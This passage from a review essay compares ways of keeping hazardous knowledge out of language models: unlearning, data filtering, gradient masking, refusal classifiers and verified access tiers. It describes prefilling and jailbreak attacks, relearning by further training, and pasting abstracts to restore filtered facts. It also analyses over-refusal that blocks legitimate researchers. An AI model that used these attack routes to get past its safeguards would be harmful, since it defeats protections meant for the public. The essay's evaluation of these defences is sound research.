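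Ronchetti thinks the outcome depends on how often a model already refuses. Making harmful continuations less likely can lead to a refusal if the model was already fairly likely to refuse, but SmolLM almost never did. The hazardous text was about hacking, while most of ConceptGuard's requests concern other subjects, so the drop on Qwen looks more like a general increase in refusals than a loss of particular knowledge. Qwen's nearly unchanged WMDP score also supports this reading.

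Granite did lose knowledge, but not very selectively. Projected LoRA removed 77% of the model's above-chance score on WMDP and 73% of its above-chance score on MMLU. Ronchetti notes that the MMLU score fell in every configuration where the WMDP score fell substantially.

### How OBU measured benign accuracy

The paper reports at least 99.6% accuracy on benign queries for both versions at this setting. This "boundary accuracy" is the share of benign queries that the model complies with rather than refuses, so a wrong answer counts as a success. The unmodified models scored between 99.6% and 100%. Granite still scored 99.8% after Projected LoRA lowered its MMLU score by 20 points, so the measure can miss serious losses of knowledge.

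The Qwen results also can't show that the projection protected anything, because the paper's table lists no loss of benign compliance when Ronchetti ran the same training without it. The version without the projection complied with slightly more harmful requests when asked directly, 4.2% against 1.5%. But when a benign question and answer came first, it complied with none, while the version with the projection complied with 15.8%. Ronchetti suggests that unconstrained training disrupted how the model processed the benign example. Testing whether that model's benign answers had become worse would help settle this.

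The paper reports that Qwen's harmful compliance on direct requests fell after unlearning from 22.5% to 3.9% in one experiment and from 17.9% to 1.5% in another. It doesn't explain why the figures differ, although both experiments apparently used the same 519 requests.

OBU lowered the WMDP score by only about one point, so there was very little to recover. The score didn't rise back during 100 steps of training on hazardous text, but this is weak evidence that OBU resists relearning.

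This is a single-author preprint about models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and it doesn't compare OBU with RMU or NPO. The derivation is sound, but the experiments don't establish that a model keeps its benign knowledge while losing the hazardous kind.

### Learning from a prompted teacher

A model can often follow an instruction to avoid one subject and still answer questions about related ones. In *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (April 2026), Zhong, Liu and Zhu try to build that behaviour into the model's parameters. Their method aims to remove the target knowledge without harming the model's general ability or its answers about related concepts. It also aims to make the model resist prefilling, an attack that starts the model's answer for it with words such as "Sure, here are the instructions".

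The researchers first prepare the training data. They use a language model to rewrite the forget passages as short questions and answers, and put general knowledge from Wikipedia into the same form. They then ask a language model for concepts that are close to the target but outside it, and write questions about those too. Gemini 3 Pro supplies the opening words for the prefilling attacks. Each collection also includes contrasting pairs, such as a question about making a cyberweapon and one about the principles of computer security.

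Zhong's team argue that a shared format keeps the aims from interfering with each other. With mixed formats, the gradients for the different aims were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.08 in the last three layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama. With everything in question-and-answer form, the cosines became strongly positive. Some of this increase may just reflect the format, since training on any two sets of short answers pushes a model toward writing short answers.

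Training uses two copies of the model. The teacher stays fixed and receives an instruction suited to each question, for example to refuse questions about the target. The student sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's scores for possible next tokens:

$$L=\sum_{i\in T}\ell\big(g_\theta^i,g_{ref}^i\big)+w\sum_{j\in S}\ell\big(g_\theta^j,g_{ref}^j\big).$$

$T$ contains the teacher's highest-scoring tokens and $S$ the student's, $g_\theta$ and $g_{ref}$ are the student's and teacher's scores, $\ell$ measures the distance between two scores, and $w$ is a weight. Suppose the student gives a high score to the name of a hacking tool, while the teacher, because of its instruction, gives it a low one. Training lowers the student's score for the name because the name is in $S$, whereas matching only the tokens in $T$ would miss it.

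The theoretical argument for a shared format comes from research on adapting models to new kinds of data. It relies on a bound that gets tighter as the collections become more alike. The bound doesn't limit the damage to any neighbouring concept, and for a model with billions of parameters, its other terms are probably too large for it to be informative.

The tests used two targets, Harry Potter and WMDP's cybersecurity material. The table gives the cybersecurity results. The forget and general scores measure overlap with reference answers, and the neighbour score comes from multiple-choice questions whose options include refusals such as "I do not know".

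| Model | Forget (lower is better) | General | Neighbours | Prefilling success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 68.5 | 88.1 | 96.3 | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 34.2 | 87.1 | 95.3 | 44.7 | 57.4 |
| DUET, an earlier teacher method | 25.5 | 91.1 | 95.3 | 24.7 | 50.6 |
| NGDiff | 17.3 | 63.8 | 90.6 | 40.0 | 59.9 |
| MOLLM | 17.2 | 66.3 | 89.7 | 35.3 | 59.8 |
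| Zhong and colleagues' method | 8.1 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 5.1 | 56.9 |
| Teacher with the right instruction | 6.7 | 93.1 | 90.7 | 3.3 | 59.9 |

NGDiff and MOLLM adjust the gradients to handle conflicts between the aims. The new method forgets far more than any other trained model and resists prefilling much better, but it has the lowest neighbour score of the five. The paper's overall score is the sum of the changes in all five columns, so the 60-point gain in forgetting easily outweighs the 7.5-point loss on neighbours. A security team that relied on those neighbouring subjects might weigh the two differently.

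Most of the neighbour loss may come from the teacher, which scored 5.6 points below the original model even though every question came with the right instruction. This setup assumes that someone has already sorted the questions into the right groups. When a model received all the instructions at once, its general score fell to 64.4 and its neighbour score to 86.0.

The trade-off was better on Harry Potter. The forget score fell from 32.1 to 2.7 and prefilling success fell from 70.5% to 12.5%, while the neighbour score rose slightly, from 57.3 to 58.5. With DUET's loss, the new method still had a neighbour score of 57.6, compared with 26.8 for DUET itself. The new training data and separate instructions therefore seem to matter much more than the new loss.

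### Who chooses the benign examples

None of these methods determines which knowledge a model should keep. Somebody has to assemble the retain set for the constrained method and label the benign queries for OBU. Zhong and colleagues use a language model to automate part of the work, but it can stay strictly outside the forget set only if somebody has decided where that set ends. If the language model omits viral vectors when listing the neighbours of pathogen engineering, the method has no examples to use in protecting that knowledge.

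Peleg and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They made a 3-billion-parameter Llama forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. A coarse dataset had direct questions about the disaster and retain questions on related topics. A finer one, SUITE, added three kinds of retain questions: ones about the shuttle's earlier flights, ones with the same form as the forget questions, and ones that use the word "Challenger" for something else, such as the ocean trench Challenger Deep.

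The constrained method reduced the model's accuracy on retained questions from 51.1% to 39.5% with the coarse data, but only to 46.8% with SUITE. Forgetting also improved, since some form of question could still recover 92% of the facts after training on the coarse data, compared with 36% after training on SUITE. These gains can't all be attributed to the retain questions, because SUITE also had more kinds of forget question, and its test questions resemble its training questions. Still, the difference between the two datasets was larger than many of the differences between methods.

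The coarse data did the most damage to knowledge very close to the target. Accuracy on other facts about the shuttle fell from 44% to 12% under the constrained method. The model also got a spelling question about the word "Challenger" wrong, presumably because the word appeared only in the forget set.

Protecting knowledge near the forget set takes more than adding general benign text. *RA$^2$* (2026) describes a method that protects this knowledge with reference points called anchors. Cutting the number of anchors from 5,000 to 512 lowered one score for nearby knowledge from 41.8 to 37.0, while the MMLU score barely changed. Cutting the general Wikipedia examples from 500 to 25 didn't lower the nearby-knowledge score. But that score varied by up to ten points between samples of Wikipedia text, so the effect of the anchors may be partly noise.

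A developer can make better use of existing retain examples. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes sampling them more often the closer they are to the forget set inside the model. This gives more protection to the knowledge that unlearning usually damages most, but it can't add a neighbouring subject that the retain set lacks. Building a set like SUITE takes more work. Peleg's team had a language model write questions at 16 levels of closeness to each of four fairly narrow topics, including the Salem witch trials, and then checked the questions by hand. Doing the same for virology would require experts to agree on which laboratory methods the model should forget and which it should keep.

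Adding more benign examples eventually interferes with forgetting. In OBU, unlearning can no longer use any direction that the developer protects. Similarly, if a retain set covers nearly everything about a virus, a constrained method can remove little without exceeding its limit.

The conflict is hardest to resolve when a vaccine researcher and an attacker type exactly the same question, because the model's activations are identical. An update that doesn't affect the response to the researcher can't affect the response to the attacker, however carefully the developer chose the benign examples.

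## Filtering, refusals and restricted access as alternatives

If a vaccine researcher and an attacker type the same question, a developer can treat them differently only by learning something about them that the question doesn't reveal. Unlearning can't make this distinction, and neither can most of its alternatives. Filtering the training data happens before the model exists and affects every user. Refusals and filters on prompts or answers depend on the request. Access rules depend on the user, so they can treat the researcher and the attacker differently.

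### Leaving the hazardous text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous text. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change.

Their filter has two stages. In the first, they had Llama 3.3 70B list key terms from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set, and a program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the data without further checks. In the second, a small classifier estimated whether each remaining document was really about the target. They trained the classifier on examples of near-hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text.

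The strict version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. The looser version did the same in the main phase, but used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% there. The classifier therefore classified nearly half of the documents flagged in that phase as harmless.

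*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter has 44% precision at 98% recall, so it catches nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. The harmless share could be higher on real training data, where hazardous documents are probably rarer than in a test sample. If 1% of documents were hazardous, a filter that removed 8.42% of all documents would discard at least seven harmless documents for every hazardous one.

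O'Brien's team trained their unfiltered model until it scored 50% on WMDP's biology questions. But they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a score of 50% on the full test is weak evidence of knowledge. They therefore used 868 questions that other models couldn't answer correctly from the options alone, and a separate test that scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models scored at chance on the separate test. On the 868 questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but retained more hazardous knowledge than models treated with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking, which resembles RMU, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to the original ones, while its activations on benign text stay the same.

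Outside biology, O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects or on tests of common sense and reading. They tested benign biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. Virology is where RMU did some of its worst damage, so the study can't show whether filtering avoids that loss. Filtering probably doesn't, because a filter that searches for terms from virology papers will remove much of the text that teaches virology.

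Filtering is clearly better than unlearning at withstanding attempts to restore hazardous knowledge. Most earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps on WMDP's biology papers. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

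The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing costs wouldn't deter a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get, and cite the $200,000 that WMDP cost. That figure is doubtful evidence because the money also paid for WMDP's questions, and the biology papers came from a public database. Text with real instructions for a weapon would be much harder to find.

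Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model resisted an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the abstract.

Filtering also seems to suit some harms better than others. O'Brien's team tested another group's models, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, filtering would do little about many of the requests in ConceptGuard,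 which depend more on a model's willingness to help than on rare knowledge.

Filtering permanently withholds knowledge from legitimate users. A biologist can't get it from the model by proving who they are, and a developer who finds that the filter removed too much has to train the model again. Filtering also shares unlearning's problem of deciding what belongs in the forget set, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge they avoided by using WMDP as their target.

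### Parameters that the developer can delete

A data filter has to find nearly every hazardous document, because the model learns from any the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of such mistakes with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which keeps the hazardous text in training but confines what the model learns from it to parameters that the developer later deletes. Wybitul and colleagues used the same kind of training in their experiment on overlapping representations.

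The developer first reserves a small part of every layer for the target subject, and a classifier sorts the training text into three groups. The table shows how the developer trains on each group when the target is biology.

| Training text | Parameters in use | Parameters that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | Only the others |
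| No label | All | All |

For a biology article, training computes a gradient for every parameter, then sets the gradients for parameters outside the reserved part of the model to zero. For text labelled as another subject, it temporarily sets the reserved parameters themselves to zero. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

This can do better than a filter because once the reserved parameters hold most of what the model knows about biology, an unlabelled biology passage mostly updates those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled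 amount. With a filter that missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

The share that leaked through fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That is encouraging, but two languages are unusually easy to separate because they have few words in common. Vaccine research and pathogen enhancement would probably be harder to separate because they use mostly the same words.

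The more realistic experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, the researchers reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. Of the non-biology articles, 10% were labeled as covering other subjects and 90% had no label. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

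SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter, as measured by how well the model predicted articles it hadn't seen. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, its final performance was worse than the weak filter's but better than the strict filter's, so it preserved some of the related knowledge that the strict filter lost.

The weak filter also made the model worse at those nearby subjects than one trained on everything, even though it removed none of their articles. In DUSK, a model trained without the forgotten document retained almost all the shared facts, but other documents stated each of those facts in full. Real subjects depend on each other more than the documents in DUSK do, so leaving biology out of the training data can make a model worse at medicine even without unlearning.

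SGTM also slows learning, so its model performed slightly worse on general subjects than the unfiltered model, by an amount equivalent to wasting 5% of the computation (6% in the paper's introduction). Both filters slightly improved general performance, because the model used the same computation to learn fewer subjects. Shilov and colleagues describe SGTM as having the better trade-off because its model has less knowledge of biology than a filtered model with equal general performance. A developer who cares more about general performance for a given amount of computation might still prefer a filter.

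To test how easily the knowledge returned, the researchers trained each model further until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 13 million tokens of biology text after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either SGTM or the strict filter.

The SGTM experiment removed all of biology, which no developer would want to do to a public model. The models were also too small for tests like WMDP, so it is still unknown whether SGTM can remove knowledge of pathogen enhancement while keeping the rest of virology. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share filtering's weakness against users who paste the missing information into the prompt.

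### Judging each request

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. The model learns from examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, and then declines similar requests. On ConceptGuard, a refusal-trained model separated harmful from benign requests better than any of the unlearned models, though it hadn't first learned the harmful answers.

A developer can also add separate filters to the model's inputs and outputs. An input filter checks the prompt and can stop it from reaching the model, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Both are often classifiers, and the developer can change them without retraining the main model.

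A filter has to hold information about whatever it screens for. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an output filter for pictures of Spiderman, which can recognise him only after training on pictures of him. A company could remove information about Spiderman from the image model and still have it elsewhere in the system. Similarly, a filter for nerve-agent recipes needs examples of them, or at least of very similar text. The danger is limited, because a classifier returns a score and can't write out a recipe, but the developer still has to collect and guard the examples. Data filtering has the same problem. O'Brien's team built their list of terms from near-hazardous papers, and they chose not to release the text their filter removed.

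Filters, refusal training and restricted access don't work well for open-weight models. A filter runs on the developer's servers between the user and the model, and somebody who has downloaded the parameters can run the model without it. Bogen and colleagues note that a company building a product on an open-weight model has to add its own filters, which an attacker won't do. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but further training can remove it. The developer also can't take back the copies or see how people use them.

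For models that stay on the developer's servers, refusals have improved. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors users across conversations. This monitoring is useful because repeated attempts give it more to detect.

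Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, relies heavily on classifiers. When they detect a possibly risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reports that an outside tester found no harmful cybersecurity request that Fable would answer in a single turn, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. More than 1,000 hours of a public bug bounty also produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly any request. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

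Anthropic says the classifiers interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admits that they sometimes catch harmless requests. But this average doesn't show that some users are affected much more than others, much as the MMLU average didn't show the loss of virology. At launch, Fable handed over most requests about biology and chemistry, so someone who used it only for biology would rarely have had access to its full ability. Anthropic said it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. One of its examples was the design of harmless viruses that deliver gene therapies, which takes skills that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

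The developer could at least correct this quickly. An August 2026 update to the classifiers led Fable to hand over roughly 85% fewer biology requests, according to a guide to biology access from IntuitionLabs. A similar correction would have required more training for a model that had unlearned virology, and an entirely new training run for a model trained on filtered data. A biologist whose question was blocked also got an answer from a slightly weaker model, whereas the unlearned models that Ko and colleagues tested often produced gibberish.

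### Judging the user

Anthropic sells the same model without some of these safeguards to approved users. In September 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company describing them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain US organisations could use it at launch.

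Anthropic has kept this arrangement for version 5.2 and opened it to more applicants. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Approved security teams can also use the advanced cybersecurity abilities of several other Claude models.

Comparing the two versions gives a rare measurement of how much safeguards reduce performance, because any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The loss is small, but the test covers science in general. Anthropic gives only the Mythos scores for cybersecurity and protein design. The loss there may be much larger, since Anthropic said in June that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. Defenders often need to perform these tasks on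 their own systems.

OpenAI also restricts access by user. Its announcement of Astra said that a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and that a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend them to more defenders. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and seemingly unrelated tasks. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore has a commercial interest in deciding who counts as a defender, which is a reason to want the criteria published.

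Checking users outside the conversation gives a developer information that no prompt can reliably provide. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 found that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. This matters less if the developer has already checked the user's organisation, but that check doesn't cover what each employee does or who might steal an account.

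The earlier calculation, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 500, shows what verification can achieve. Suppose that 10,000 people want an answer and 100 of them would misuse it. Answering everyone has a value of 9,900 − 50,000 = −40,100, and answering nobody has a value of zero. Now suppose that verification admits 30% of the honest users and one of the malicious ones. The value becomes

$$2{,}970 - 500 = 2{,}470,$$

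which is a quarter of the 9,900 that a perfect check would achieve. These numbers are invented, but they show where the cost falls. The 6,930 honest users who don't get in lose the answer completely, and they are likely to include students, independent researchers and people at small organisations who can't easily prove what they do.

Restricted access has drawbacks even for approved users. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos models by default, which could be difficult for a hospital or a company with confidential code. It also suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time, and restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved. A security team that depended on the model had no control over the interruption.

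The methods that act on training data could also support different levels of access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give a filtered model a database of dual-use papers and let only trusted users search it. With SGTM, one training run produces a full model and, after the deletion, a restricted one. In either case, a jailbreak of the public version couldn't extract knowledge that the model never stored or no longer has. Fable, by contrast, still has everything Mythos has. A developer could release the restricted SGTM model with open weights and keep the full one on its own servers. Nobody has shown that this works for a large model or for a target as narrow as weapons knowledge.

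### Testing "everything but X"

Bogen and colleagues urge policymakers not to expect unlearning to produce a model that can do "everything but X". A general-purpose model is useful because it can combine and extend what it has learned. They argue that this ability also lets it reach the forbidden result in other ways after a small, targeted change, and that reliably preventing this would make the model much less useful. They accept that developers can limit models in various ways, but they don't accept that any one method will work in every context.

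*Deep Ignorance* counts against the claim only if X consists of specific facts. If X means answering WMDP's biology questions from memory, the filtered models come fairly close to doing everything except X. But they could answer similar questions when given the relevant abstract, so they had lost the stored facts and kept the ability to use them. The unfiltered model was also weak, and a much stronger model might work out more of the missing facts from the text left after filtering. "Everything except X" has to include virology too, which the researchers didn't test separately.

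The Wikipedia experiment fits the claim better. When the target is larger and more connected to other knowledge, a developer has to remove more along with it. Even a filter that removed only biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science.

Fable 5.2 comes closer to "everything but X" than any of the unlearned models, since it lost less than a point on a broad test of research tasks. That is hard to call serious damage, so Bogen and colleagues' argument seems too pessimistic about whole systems. The argument still holds for the model inside the system, because Mythos uses the same parameters and can do what Fable's classifiers block. A biologist or security researcher without approval may also have wanted the model mostly for the blocked tasks.

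The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which can't rely on the classifiers and identity checks that make Fable possible. Their developers can change only the training data and the parameters. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, even filtering combined with circuit breaking failed against an attacker who trained the model further and then gave it the relevant abstract.
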